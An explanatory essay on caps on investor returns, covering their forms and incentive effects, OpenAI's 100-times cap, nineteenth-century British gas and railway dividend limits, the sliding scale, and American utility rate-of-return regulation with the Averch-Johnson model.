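# Caps on investor returns: how they have worked and whether they change behavior

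## What a return cap is and how to tell whether it binds

A return cap limits how much investors may receive from an enterprise. Once they have received the permitted amount, any money left over goes to someone else, whom economists call the residual claimant. In an ordinary company, the shareholders are the residual claimants, and there is no limit on what they can earn. Under a return cap, the residual claimant may be the company's customers, who get lower prices, or a charity, a community or the state.

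Legislatures and regulators have put return caps on gas companies, railways, electric utilities, health insurers and housing companies, often in exchange for a monopoly or a subsidy. Some founders have also chosen to cap investors' returns because they wanted outside investment without giving investors a claim on all future earnings. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019).

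A cap binds when investors would receive more without it. It can change what investors or managers do only if it binds. For example, a limit of 50 percent a year would not affect a company that will never earn 10 percent.

### Five forms

A hypothetical company has $100 million of shareholders' money in it, with annual revenue of $200 million and profit of $30 million. Without a cap, all $30 million belongs to the shareholders. The table shows each of the five common forms of cap applied to this company, using invented cap levels.

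| Form of cap | Level in the example | What investors may take of the $30 million | What raises the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend limit | 6% of share capital | $6 million | More share capital |
| Permitted return on a capital base | 9% of $100 million | $9 million | A larger capital base |
| Limit on profit as a share of revenue | 5% of revenue | $10 million | More revenue, even if it only covers higher costs |
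| Multiple of the sum invested | 3 times, over the life of the investment | $30 million a year until the total reaches $300 million, then nothing | More money invested |
| Charge on profit above a threshold | 50% of profit above $20 million | $25 million | A higher threshold, or profit spread over more years or companies |

A dividend limit restricts only what a company pays out as dividends. The other $24 million stays in the company, where it can pay for expansion or lower prices. Shareholders may still get it later by selling the company or closing it down. Some organizations prevent this with an asset lock, a rule that requires their assets to be used for their stated purpose.

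Rate-of-return regulation limits a company's return by setting its prices. The regulator adds up the company's costs, adds a permitted return calculated as a percentage of its capital base, and sets prices that should bring in the total. If the regulator's forecasts are right, the company earns no excess, and customers get what would have been the excess through lower bills.

Limiting profit to a share of revenue allows a company to earn more when its costs rise, if it can pass those costs on to its customers. If profit may be 5 percent of revenue, costs make up the other 95 percent, so each extra dollar of cost passed on raises the permitted profit by about 5 cents.

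A cap set as a multiple limits the total investors receive, however long it takes to reach. In the example, investors take everything for ten years and then nothing. A charge on profit above a threshold is the mildest of the five and is not strictly a ceiling unless the rate is 100 percent, because at lower rates investors keep part of every extra dollar.

### Turning a multiple into a yearly rate

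A cap of 100 times the investment sounds far looser than a cap of 6 percent a year. It is, but how much looser depends on how long the investor waits. If an investor receives M times the original sum in a single payment after T years, the yearly rate of return r satisfies

(1 + r)^T = M, and so r = M^(1/T) − 1.

Multiplying an investment by 100 requires an annual return of about 151 percent over 5 years, 58 percent over 10, 26 percent over 20 and 17 percent over 30. At 6 percent a year, it takes 79 years. Smaller multiples require more ordinary rates. Tripling an investment takes about 12 percent a year over 10 years and under 6 percent over 20.

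The formula assumes one payment at the end, so investors who get some of the money earlier earn a higher yearly return than the formula gives. A cap set as a multiple of the investment allows the same total whether the money arrives in year 10 or year 20, so investors who expect to reach the cap have a reason to want the money sooner. A cap set as a yearly rate that accumulates while they wait removes most of that reason.

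### A cap that investors reach once in a hundred times

The yearly rate doesn't account for the chance of losing money. A return of 58 percent a year is enormous if it is certain, but may be too little if the investor will probably lose everything. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a risky company, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion.

| Outcome | Chance | Payoff without the cap | Payoff with the cap |
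|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate success | 9% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extreme success | 1% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected payoff | | $59 million | $19 million |

The expected payoff is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Without the cap, the moderate success contributes $9 million and the extreme success $50 million. The cap cuts that $50 million to $10 million. It applies in only one case out of a hundred, but it removes two thirds of the investor's expected value and shifts that $40 million to the residual claimant. TechCrunch used the same figures in 2019 to explain OpenAI's cap, noting that a $10 million investment had to generate $1 billion before the limit applied. That describes the payouts correctly, but it can give the impression that such a high limit costs investors almost nothing.

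Real payoffs in venture capital, the business of funding young companies, are similarly lopsided. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, published data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures in which almost two thirds of financings lost money and fewer than 4 percent returned at least ten times the investment. An analysis from the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, lists the frequency of outliers of 20, 50 or 100 times as one of only three factors that determine how much cash a fund's backers finally keep. The invented example is cruder, with more complete failures and more large successes, since one investment in ten returns at least tenfold. But in both the example and the real data, a few rare outcomes account for much of the value, and a cap set at a high multiple cuts off those outcomes.

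The loss matters most when the investor decides whether to invest. Over ten years, an expected payoff of $59 million on $10 million is a return of about 19 percent a year. With the cap, the expected payoff is $19 million, or under 7 percent a year. An investor who requires 10 percent needs an expected payoff of about $26 million and will refuse the capped deal, even though the company has not earned anything yet and may never come near the limit. To attract that investor by changing only the cap, the founders would have to raise it to about 169 times the investment.

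### Incentives far below the cap and close to it

Once the investment is made, the same cap can stop affecting what the investor wants the company to do. Suppose that after five years the company is a moderate success and the investor's stake is worth $100 million, a tenth of the cap. If a cost saving adds $10 million to the value of the stake, the investor gains the full $10 million with or without the cap. The capped investor therefore wants the same decisions on pricing, hiring or which products to drop as any other investor would.

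The exceptions are decisions that mainly affect the extreme outcome. Suppose a decision at the start would turn one failure in ninety into a $5 billion result, raising the chance of that result from 1 percent to 2 percent. This is worth $50 million to an uncapped investor and $10 million to a capped one, so both favor it, but the capped investor will pay only a fifth as much for it.

Near the cap, capped and uncapped investors can prefer different choices. Suppose the stake has grown to $900 million, and the company can choose between a sale that secures that sum and a gamble with an even chance of $2.4 billion or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.2 billion on average, so an uncapped investor who cares only about averages prefers it. The capped investor has an even chance of collecting $1 billion or nothing, an average of $500 million, and so prefers the sale. An investor already above the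 cap has even less reason to gamble, since more profit brings no gain and a bad year could still bring a loss.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* considers someone who can make results more variable at no cost and without improving them on average. It concludes that the way to deter this is a reward whose value to that person rises by less with each further improvement in results. A return cap has that effect around the limit, but it does nothing to deter the owners of a nearly bankrupt company, who have little left to lose and may gamble freely.

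Venture investors often hold preferred shares, which pay them a fixed sum from the sale of a company before the ordinary shareholders receive anything. Some of these shares also receive part of the remainder, up to a cap on the total payout. *Why Valuation is Overvalued, Part II* (2014), by the law firm Farrell Fritz, puts this cap at two to three times the investment in most cases. In one of the firm's examples, an investor pays $10 million for half of a company, with a cap of 1.5 times. If the company sells for $20 million, the investor receives $15 million, made up of the original $10 million and half of the other $10 million. If it sells for $30 million, the investor still receives $15 million. Between those prices every extra dollar goes to the ordinary shareholders, so an investor offered $20 million for the company has no reason to bargain for more or to wait, even if it might be worth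 $30 million in two years. Startup Company Lawyer's *Why do preferred stockholders have odd economic incentives upon a sale* (2008) gives a similar example with a cap of three times, in which the preferred holders receive the same amount at any price from $50 million to $60 million.

Both examples are calculations, not observations of what investors did. They also understate the problem for a true return cap, because preferred shareholders can escape the flat stretch by converting to ordinary shares when the price is high enough. Investors under a return cap usually have no such option, so their payout stays flat however high the price goes.

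The residual claimant has the opposite incentive, because it gets nothing from the $900 million sale and an average of $700 million from the gamble. So a cap makes investors more cautious near the limit and gives the residual claimant a strong incentive to take risks. Which incentive prevails depends on who controls the company. If a charity owns everything above the cap and also appoints the board, the cap has only moved the profit motive from the investors to the charity.

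### Moving money and changing decisions

People propose return caps for two purposes, which are easily confused. The first is to give the largest gains to a different party while the enterprise does what it would have done anyway. The second is to change what the enterprise does, for instance to make it charge less or take fewer risks. A cap meant only to redistribute works best when nobody changes their behavior because of it, but that same result is a failure for a cap meant to change behavior, even if it later redirects billions.

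Two papers on the same proposal show the difference. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) recommends that AI companies commit in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits. It focuses mainly on distribution, because advanced AI might bring vast profits to very few owners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a pledge to a mathematical model of companies racing to build a transformative AI system. In the model, the pledge shrinks the winner's prize and spreads the risk of losing the race, so it can change how much safety the winner chooses. The safety result depends on the model's assumption that no company can reach windfall profits without risking disaster.

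The later paper also argues that companies give up little expected revenue by signing, since a windfall is unlikely. This holds only if the possible profit is not large enough to offset the low odds. In the $10 million example, the extreme outcome has a 1 percent chance but accounts for 85 percent of the expected value.

The example also shows how a distant cap might change a decision. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of the $5 billion outcome from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. It would cost an uncapped investor $10 million in expectation. A capped investor would lose only $2 million, and the residual claimant would bear the other $8 million. If the residual claimant controls the company and cares mostly about income, the company is no more willing to take the precaution than it would be without the cap.

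### What people do about a binding cap

Investors and managers can respond to a binding cap in several ways besides accepting less money. If the cap is a percentage of a capital base, they can enlarge the base. At a permitted return of 9 percent, another $10 million of plant lets them earn another $900,000 a year, whether or not customers need the plant. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* that a monopoly with a limit on its rate of return will not produce at the lowest cost and may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss.

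A company with a capped return can also let its costs rise. Cost padding means raising recorded costs above what the company would otherwise have chosen, so that profit stays under a limit. In the classic account, *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (1962), Alchian and Kessel argued that "inefficiency" is a free good for a company able to earn more than its permitted return. If the owners are already at the limit, a manager who saves a million dollars on offices gains them nothing, while one who spends it at least gets the offices. Alchian and Kessel expected that managers would likely choose large expense accounts, shorter hours and pleasant colleagues. They denied that this was inefficiency in the strict sense, since the managers are getting something they want. Still, money that people can spend only through the business gives them less satisfaction than money they can take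 home.

If the argument is right, a binding cap should also affect behavior that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. An employer who turns away a productive worker out of prejudice normally loses profit, but loses less under a binding cap. Alchian and Kessel used this to explain data from the economist Gary Becker in which monopolistic enterprises discriminated against Black workers more often than competitive ones did. The data fit this explanation, although monopolies also differ from competitive companies in other ways. Alchian and Kessel also thought that the cap need not be formal. A very large company may behave as though it had one if it fears that looking too profitable will lead to government action.

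Moving profit to an affiliate takes less effort than building unneeded plant. The capped company overpays an uncapped affiliate for fuel, software or management services. The overpayment counts as a cost for the capped company and as profit for the affiliate, and the same owners collect it. Regulators can compare the price with what outsiders charge, but only where outsiders sell something comparable.

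When a cap applies year by year, investors can benefit from delaying profit, because profit above this year's limit is worth nothing to them but may fit under the limit in a leaner year. The best-known evidence comes from caps on managers' bonuses, which work in a similar way. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied 94 large American industrial companies, 30 of which had bonus plans with both a minimum profit and a maximum. He looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that does not come from the year's cash flow and over which managers have some discretion. Among companies with similar cash flows, those whose managers had hit the maximum reported lower accruals than those with no maximum in nine comparisons out of ten. When managers had a maximum but had not reached it, accruals were higher in nine comparisons out of ten, as one would expect if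 managers were shifting profit between years.

Healy's other test, of formal changes in accounting method, did not show the pattern, and later work has been mixed. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* notes that one team in 1995 could not replicate all of Healy's findings and that another found the opposite. The second team disagreed about whether managers write profits down further in a bad year, which bears more on the minimum than on the cap. Delay is a plausible response to a yearly limit, and the evidence for it is decent but contested.

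Investors can also respond openly, by asking for a higher cap or by negotiating at the outset for an escalator, a clause that raises the cap by a set percentage each year. Or the company can abandon the cap altogether, as OpenAI did when it announced in 2025 that it would replace its capped structure with ordinary stock.

### Tests for a binding cap

The clearest sign that an enterprise reached its cap is that it paid some excess to the residual claimant. If it never paid any, the cap may have been so high that profits never came near it, or it may have been low and managers may have kept profits beneath it by padding costs or moving money elsewhere.

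The distribution of profits helps show whether a cap binds. If the cap is too high to matter, profits should scatter below it without clustering near it. If managers are steering under it, profits should pile up at or just below the limit, a pattern economists call bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews the method for measuring this, which began in the study of taxes and has spread to regulation, welfare programs and other fields. The researcher estimates how many companies would have landed near the threshold without it and compares that with the number that did. With return caps, a cluster can also come from the regulator, because setting prices to produce a 9 percent return will produce a cluster at 9 percent even if no manager has adjusted results to stay under the cap. The method also needs many companies or many years, so it is of little use for a single company with a single cap.

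Changes in the rule give better and more direct evidence of whether a cap affects companies' decisions. If a legislature lowers a cap and costs then rise at the companies under it, but not at similar companies elsewhere, the cap is the likely cause. Without the comparison, a recession or a jump in fuel prices could explain the same rise. The size of the excess a company hands over is weaker evidence, because a company can hand over a large excess without having changed anything it did.

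A final test of whether a cap binds is how much people will give up to remove it. In the $10 million example, removing the cap on the first day is worth $40 million to the investor, but removing it is worth nothing once the company has settled into moderate success with no prospect of more. Investors who pay heavily or lobby hard to lift a cap therefore probably expect profits above it, even if none have arrived yet. This is weaker evidence when removal brings other benefits, such as a simpler structure or easier fundraising, because investors are then paying for those too.

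## Dividend limits on British gas and railway companies

In nineteenth-century Britain, a company that wanted to lay gas pipes under the streets or build a railway across other people's land needed an act of Parliament. The act often left the company with little local competition, so Parliament set a dividend limit of 10 percent a year in both industries to stop shareholders from collecting monopoly profits. Most railway investors earned far less than that, and their cap was never used, but gas investors reached theirs and then found ways to earn more.

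### The railway cap of 1844

Parliament first tried to limit only the tolls for using the track. It had expected a railway to work like a turnpike road, with rival carriers running their own engines and paying the owner a toll. In 1853 Edward Cardwell told the House of Commons that William Huskisson had limited profit from tolls to 10 percent, but that this failed because companies ended up managing railways in a completely different way from what Huskisson had anticipated (Hansard, 1853). Rival carriers could not get water for their engines or use the stations, so the owner of the track ran the trains too, and the law did not regulate what it charged for carrying people and goods (Bailey, 2003, *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*).

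William Gladstone, who headed the Board of Trade, the government's trade department, tried again to limit railway profits in 1844. The *Railway Regulation Act 1844* applied to lines that Parliament authorized from that year on. Once 21 years had passed, counting from the January after a line was authorized, the Treasury could review the line's average profit over the previous three years. If this was at least 10 percent of paid-up capital, the money shareholders had put in, the Treasury could lower the line's charges to bring profit down to 10 percent. But it then had to guarantee the shareholders 10 percent for as long as the lower charges lasted, so if it cut charges too far, taxpayers would owe the shareholders the difference.

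The Treasury could also buy the line after the same wait, for 25 times its average yearly profit. The act allowed a purchase at any rate of profit, although Bailey writes that this power too required a profit above 10 percent. A line with £1 million of capital would cost £1 million if it earned 4 percent and £2.5 million if it earned 10 percent. Owners of a line earning less than 10 percent could seek a higher price through arbitration.

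No government ever used either power. By the time the first lines became eligible, at the end of 1865, profits were too low. Charles Dickens's magazine *All the Year Round*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, reported that £443.5 million was invested in railways at that date and that the average dividend was 4.4 percent. Some lines may have earned much more than the average, but a Royal Commission that reported in 1867 could not tell which. As Bailey recounts, the companies' accounts were incomplete and used different methods, although the act had required proper accounts for the three years before a line became eligible. The commission also found that many stretches of line were exempt because Parliament had authorized them before 1844. These included the most profitable railways of the time. William Galt, a campaigner for state ownership, told the commission that the principal lines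 had been paying 8 and 10 percent in 1844.

The Treasury also needed another act of Parliament to fund any guarantee or purchase. In an 1888 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP George Howell recalled that the Commons had declined to go ahead in 1865 because it thought the terms exorbitant. By 1888 the average dividend on ordinary railway shares was 3.94 percent.

The railway cap never bound, so it offers no evidence on how a binding cap changes behavior, but two people had predicted what would happen under one. In a speech of 1836 quoted by Bailey, James Morrison, a wealthy draper and MP, called dividend limits useless because the public could not trace the "thousand channels" through which a company might pay its shareholders under other names. In 1843 the economist J. R. McCulloch warned that a dividend limit would tempt a prosperous company into side ventures of doubtful value. The experience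 of the gas companies soon tested both predictions.

### The gas dividend limit of 1847

The *Gasworks Clauses Act 1847* was a set of standard terms that Parliament could write into the act of any new gas company. Under these terms, a company could not pay annual dividends of more than 10 percent of its paid-up capital unless its own act set a different figure. It could exceed the limit only to make up for earlier years in which the dividend had fallen short.

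Suppose a company with £100,000 of paid-up capital pays only 6 percent in each of its first two years, a total of £8,000 less than the 10 percent limit allows. If it makes £20,000 in the third year, it can pay the usual £10,000 and the missing £8,000. The remaining £2,000 goes into a reserve fund, which the company invests until it reaches a tenth of nominal capital, here £10,000. The company can use the reserve to bring dividends up to 10 percent in later bad years. The limit was therefore closer to a cap on the average dividend over many years than on each year's dividend, which gave companies less reason to move profit from good years to bad ones.

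Customers were entitled to any profit left over, but they had to petition for it. Any two of them could ask a court to appoint an accountant to examine the company's books. The court would order a price cut large enough to bring profit back to about 10 percent if profits had exceeded the limit, the reserve was full, and shareholders had received their permitted dividends. Customers whose petition proved groundless could have to pay the costs.

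London gas companies were in an even safer position. Viscount Cardwell (formerly Edward Cardwell) complained in 1876 that later acts had made 10 percent their minimum dividend as well as their maximum. In the same Lords debate, recorded in Hansard, the Marquess of Salisbury made a Victorian version of the cost-padding argument, saying that this left the companies with no reason to economize or improve their manufacturing. But he was defending a bill and gave no figures for wasted costs.

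### New shares at half price

The share price is better evidence that the gas cap was binding. Salisbury told the Lords that the London companies could sell £100 of nominal capital for £200. Investors were therefore willing to accept about 5 percent on their money, half of what the law allowed the original shareholders. This gap let companies turn profits above the limit into permitted dividends.

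An 1863 act required gas companies whose shares traded above face value to offer any new shares to existing shareholders first. Companies sold these shares at par, meaning face value. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with a face value of £100, pays the full 10 percent dividend on them and earns a profit of £15,000 a year. Its reserve is full, so the remaining £5,000 a year should go to lower gas prices. The company then raises £50,000 for new works that add nothing to its profit. The table compares a sale at par with a sale at the market price of £200.

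| | Sold at par to existing shareholders | Sold at auction |
|---|---|---|
| New shares needed to raise £50,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Immediate gain to existing shareholders | £50,000 | £0 |
| Total permitted dividends | £15,000 a year | £12,500 a year |
| Left for lower gas prices | £0 | £2,500 a year |

If the company sells the new shares at par, shareholders pay £100 for shares worth £200, and the larger capital base lets the company pay out all the excess profit as dividends. It stays within the limit because it pays no more than 10 percent on any share. Auctioning the shares instead prevents the immediate gain and halves the increase in permitted dividends. The company can still build works nobody needs, but its shareholders no longer have their main reason to want them.

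Henry Raikes, who oversaw private bills in the House of Commons, proposed in 1877 to require auctions or tenders in every bill that let a gas company raise more capital. Hansard records his example of a company that had increased its capital from £16,000 to £24,000 and now wanted £48,000 more at 7 percent. The local authority had offered £110,000 for the whole business, but the company had refused this as too low. If the limit on the £24,000 was 10 percent, the offer was about 46 times the permitted yearly dividend. Raikes argued that the difference between £24,000 and £110,000 should have gone to customers.

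Some companies used more direct methods. The *Imperial Gas Act 1869* states that a London gas company had spent more than £280,000 of its profits on capital works, and that an act of 1854 had let it issue bonds for that sum to its shareholders. Parliament had therefore approved one of the methods Morrison described.

Opponents of compulsory auctions had one good argument, which was that closing the loophole would take money from shareholders who had never gained from it. The MP Hunter Rodwell pointed out that people buying gas shares had paid more because they expected to receive cheap new shares later. Someone who paid £200 for a share was earning only 5 percent, and the profit from the loophole had gone to the seller. Rodwell also warned that extending pipes to outlying districts might earn little, so selling the new shares to outsiders could reduce the existing shareholders' dividends.

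The Commons put off a decision on Raikes's general rule that day. But auction clauses were already in the 1876 acts for the Gas Light and Coke Company and the South Metropolitan Gas Company in London, and in acts for Nottingham, Bristol, Newcastle and several other towns. William Forster, who had chaired the 1875 committee on London gas, recalled that the powerful London companies had hardly opposed the clauses. In exchange, the companies had received a dividend limit that could rise.

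### The sliding scale

Under a sliding scale, a company could pay a higher dividend if it charged less for gas, and had to pay a lower one if it charged more. Parliament first used the scale for the port of Grimsby in 1867. Forster's committee recommended it for London after hearing from George Livesey of the South Metropolitan company, who wanted customers to be "in a sense partners" in the business. Livesey's employers opposed it, and *The London gas industry in the 1880s* (2013) recounts that some in the industry called for his dismissal.

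Salisbury explained the terms of the 1876 bill for the Gas Light and Coke Company. The standard price was 3 shillings and 9 pence, or 45 pence, per 1,000 cubic feet, and the standard dividend was 10 percent. Each penny off the price raised the permitted dividend by 5 shillings per £100 of capital, or a quarter of a percentage point. Each penny added to the price lowered it by the same amount. At a price of p pence,

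permitted dividend (%) = 10 + 0.25 × (45 − p).

On Salisbury's figures, the company has about £6 million of capital and sells 10 billion cubic feet of gas a year. If it cuts its price from 45 pence to 42, customers save £125,000. The permitted dividend rises to 10.75 percent, which is worth £45,000 to shareholders if the company can earn it. To cover both, the company needs £170,000 from lower costs or higher sales, and shareholders keep about 26 percent of that. Under the fixed limit, they would keep nothing. If the company instead raises its price to 48 pence, the permitted dividend falls to 9.25 percent.

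The Earl of Camperdown objected that higher dividends would make the companies more expensive if London ever wanted to buy them. He proposed an amendment to value them as though they still paid 10 percent. Salisbury replied that if the price of gas fell by 8 pence and the dividend rose to 12 percent, a buyer would have to pay £2.4 million more, but customers would save that much in less than eight years. The amendment lost by 27 votes to 24.

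Cardwell's objection was harder to answer. Gas consumption was growing by about 7 percent a year, so the price was likely to fall anyway. The sliding scale would then reward shareholders for growth in demand and better technology, whether or not managers had helped to lower the price.

### Whether the sliding scale worked better

Cardwell was at least partly right. Hammond, Johnes and Robinson (2000) note in *Technical Efficiency under Alternative Regulatory Regimes* that the scale took no account of the general level of prices. Prices were falling when it was introduced, so they conclude that companies almost certainly paid higher dividends without becoming more efficient. But after 1914, wartime inflation raised costs above what the standard prices could cover, and the government suspended the scale in 1918. When the scale returned in 1920, the Board of Trade could revise the standard price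 as costs changed.

The experience of the two big London gas companies suggests that management mattered too, because the sliding scale let owners benefit from cheaper gas but could not ensure that a company was well run. *The London gas industry in the 1880s* describes the scale as only a partial solution to the industry's problems. Both companies had a sliding scale, but the South Metropolitan became known for low prices and good quality, and the Gas Light and Coke Company north of the river did not match it. An Open University page, *It's 1892 and the future's bright*, reproduces a report of an 1892 meeting at which the Gas Light and Coke Company proposed a 12 percent dividend even though it had recently raised its price.

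Hammond and colleagues made a wider comparison using data from 1937, when private gas companies operated under three systems. Some had fixed maximum prices and dividends, the closest successor to the 1847 limit. Others used the sliding scale, and a third group used the basic price system, which the South Metropolitan had introduced in 1920. The South Metropolitan could pay its shareholders 5 percent even if its price rose. If it charged less than a basic price of 11 pence per therm, a unit of heat, it could also distribute up to a third of what customers saved, split equally between shareholders and employees.

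The economists studied the 117 private companies for which they could find labor costs. They scored each company by comparing its gas output with the labor, coal, coke, oil and length of mains it used. A score of 1 means that no company or combination of companies in the sample made the same amount of gas with proportionally less of every input. A score of 0.8 means that the company should have been able to make the same amount of gas with 80 percent of each input.

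| System | Companies | Average score | Share with a score of 1 | Average gas made, million cubic feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum price | 24 | 0.79 | 37% | 445 |
| Sliding scale | 70 | 0.83 | 27% | 694 |
| Basic price | 23 | 0.94 | 56% | 4,332 |

These results give little support to the sliding scale. Companies under it scored slightly higher on average than those with fixed limits, by 0.04, but fewer of them reached the top score. Judging by the variation that Hammond and colleagues report, a difference this small between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

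The basic price companies' lead is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the system may not have caused it. These companies were about ten times the size of those with fixed limits. The method compares each company with others of similar size, but the largest have few peers, which tends to raise their scores. Companies also chose whether to adopt the basic price system, and well-run ones may have been keener to do so. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a company's system may have been related to its efficiency, and that they could not test this. By 1937, most urban homes also had electricity, so competition gave every gas company a reason to keep its costs down. All three systems ended when the government nationalized the industry after the Second World War.

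## Allowed returns for American utilities

About three quarters of American electricity and gas customers buy from a private company with a local monopoly. A state commission sets the company's prices at a level that should produce a permitted return, rather than using a sliding scale like Britain's. State commissions have regulated utilities for more than a century and still rely mainly on this method, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024).

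### How a rate case works

A utility that wants to change its prices usually has to file a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, describe the usual steps. The company submits its planned spending, and the commission decides which costs are reasonable, often using a single "test year" as a guide. It then sets prices to bring in a total called the revenue requirement:

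revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × capital base).

The capital base, which utilities call the rate base, is the value of the company's power plants, lines, trucks and buildings. Investors gradually recover what they spent on these assets through depreciation, and the permitted return is in addition to that.

Suppose a utility has a capital base of $1 billion. Half came from lenders, who charge 5 percent interest, and half from shareholders, whom the commission allows to earn 10 percent. The overall allowed return is therefore 7.5 percent.

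| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs, such as fuel and wages | $265 million |
| Depreciation | $40 million |
| Taxes | $20 million |
| Return of 7.5% on $1 billion | $75 million |
| Revenue requirement | $400 million |

If the company expects to sell 4 billion kilowatt-hours, the commission sets the price at 10 cents each. Customers repay operating costs dollar for dollar, with no profit added, so only a larger capital base raises the permitted profit. Under a limit on profit as a share of revenue, higher operating costs would raise it too.

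The permitted return is a target built into the price, and the company may earn more or less. If it cuts its operating costs by $10 million soon after the decision, the price stays at 10 cents and shareholders receive $60 million instead of $50 million, before any extra tax. That is a return of 12 percent on their $500 million. They keep the gain until the next rate case, when the commission lowers the price to reflect the lower costs. If costs rise by $10 million instead, shareholders earn 8 percent. Many commissions let prices adjust automatically for fuel costs between cases, so changes in fuel prices have less effect on profit.

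Actual returns have stayed close to allowed returns. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *Regulated equity returns*, found that shareholders of 15 large utility companies earned 96 percent of the allowed return on average from 1980 to 2018. The comparison is approximate because the earnings are those of parent companies, some of which also own other businesses.

### Why a utility might build too much

A utility can gain from spending more on capital if the permitted return is higher than the return investors require. Suppose investors require 7 percent a year, averaged over lenders and shareholders, and the commission permits 9 percent. The utility needs more power and can either buy it from a neighbor for $8 million a year or build a plant for $100 million. Before fuel and taxes, the plant costs $10 million a year: $7 million for the return investors require and $3 million for depreciation.

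| | Buy power | Build a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including the return investors require | $8 million | $10 million |
| Amount customers pay | $8 million | $12 million |
| Profit beyond what investors require | $0 | $2 million |

Shareholders do better if the company builds the plant, although buying power is cheaper.

Averch and Johnson worked out the general case in 1962 and applied it to the telephone and telegraph industry. Their model has a monopoly that uses capital K and labor L, where labor stands for everything that is not capital. Its revenue is R, the wage is w, and investors require a return of r on capital. The regulator permits a return of s, which is higher than r but lower than the monopoly could earn without regulation. The company chooses K and L to maximize

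profit = R − wL − rK

subject to

(R − wL)/K ≤ s.

If the limit binds, R − wL equals sK, so profit equals (s − r)K. The company can then increase its profit only by using more capital. To find out how far it will go, we can add the limit to the profit formula with a multiplier λ, which measures how much the company would gain if the regulator relaxed the limit slightly:

H = R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

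Let R_K and R_L be the extra revenue from one more unit of capital or labor. At the maximum, the derivatives of H with respect to K and L are both zero, which gives

(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs and (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0.

As McKay (1978) shows in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, λ lies between 0 and 1. We can therefore divide by 1 − λ and rearrange:

R_L = w and R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ).

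The company hires labor until the last dollar spent on it brings in a dollar. But R_K is less than r, so the company keeps adding capital after new capital stops covering its cost. If r is 7 percent, s is 9 percent and λ is 0.5, the last $100 of capital brings in only $5 a year, although investors require $7. The cost of producing a given output is lowest when R_K/R_L equals r/w. The company's ratio is lower, so it could produce the same amount more cheaply with less capital and more labor.

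People often overstate this result. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that the regulated company uses more capital than the cheapest way of producing its own output would require, but does not necessarily produce more, or use more capital per worker, than an unregulated monopoly would. The waste also does not shrink as the regulator lowers s toward r. With a lower s, each unit of capital has to bring in less, so the company can afford to carry more of it. If s equals r, profit is zero whatever the company does, so it has no reason to prefer a cheap method to an expensive one.

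### How delay changes the incentives

The model assumes that the limit applies at every moment. The economist Paul Joskow objected in 1974 that commissions set prices and then leave them alone until the next rate case. Joskow and Noll (1981) restated the objection in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*. A company keeps whatever it saves between cases, so it has a reason to cut costs. It gains from waste only when its profits are close to the level it expects to trigger a review.

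Delays in updating prices also make building an unnecessary plant less attractive. Suppose the utility in the last example finishes its $100 million plant just after a rate case, and the next case is three years away. Until then, prices cover neither the plant nor purchased power, and the plant costs shareholders $2 million a year more than buying power would. They lose $6 million over the three years, then need another three years of $2 million gains to recover it. Because a plant can stay in the capital base for decades, this delay weakens the incentive to build but doesn't remove it.

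Joskow and Noll had other objections to the model's assumptions. Commissions can refuse to let a company charge customers for obviously wasteful spending, although they rarely have the staff to check closely. Building a large plant can also take several times as long as the interval between rate cases, so a company can't easily adjust its capital to the limit on returns. Companies also have some control over the timing of cases, and they ask for higher prices when profits are low. Commissions were less eager to act when profits were high. Joskow's 1974 paper examined 174 cases from 1958 to 1972, and Rode and Fischbeck summarize it as finding that commissions tended to ignore excess profits as long as prices were falling.

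The two accounts of regulation predict that utilities will prefer different contracts for new plants. Joskow and Noll describe a 1980 paper by Burness and colleagues in which the Averch–Johnson model implies that a utility will prefer a fixed-price contract, and Joskow's account implies that it will prefer a cost-plus contract, which pays the builder's costs plus a fee. Sales of nuclear plants rose substantially when manufacturers switched from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. This favors Joskow's account, but Joskow and Noll note that the switch could have had other causes.

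### Tests on power plants

Three economists in the mid-1970s reported that utilities used too much capital, and a fourth found that they did not. All four studied power plants, where a company can spend more on equipment to burn less fuel. McKay then reconstructed the data from three of the studies and concluded that none of the four had measured the effect properly.

Courville estimated how much electricity new steam plants built between 1948 and 1966 produced from a given plant cost and quantity of fuel. The results implied that companies had spent too much on capital compared with fuel. McKay objected that a plant's total cost depends heavily on its size, which a company chooses to meet peak demand. Only the part of the cost that makes a plant more efficient can replace fuel. When McKay applied Courville's equation to 29 plants that were either government-owned or in Texas, which had no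 statewide commission, extra capital appeared to produce no extra electricity. The method would therefore have found excess capital even where state limits on returns did not apply.

Spann estimated λ, the multiplier in the model, using plants from 1961 to 1963 and found it clearly above zero. McKay's version of the calculation gave 0.58. But a positive λ shows only that the limit binds. Taxes fall more heavily on capital than on fuel, which could cancel out the incentive to use too much capital. McKay also suspected that the estimate was just the average ratio of the cost of capital to the permitted return, in which case it would provide no evidence about how companies chose their equipment.

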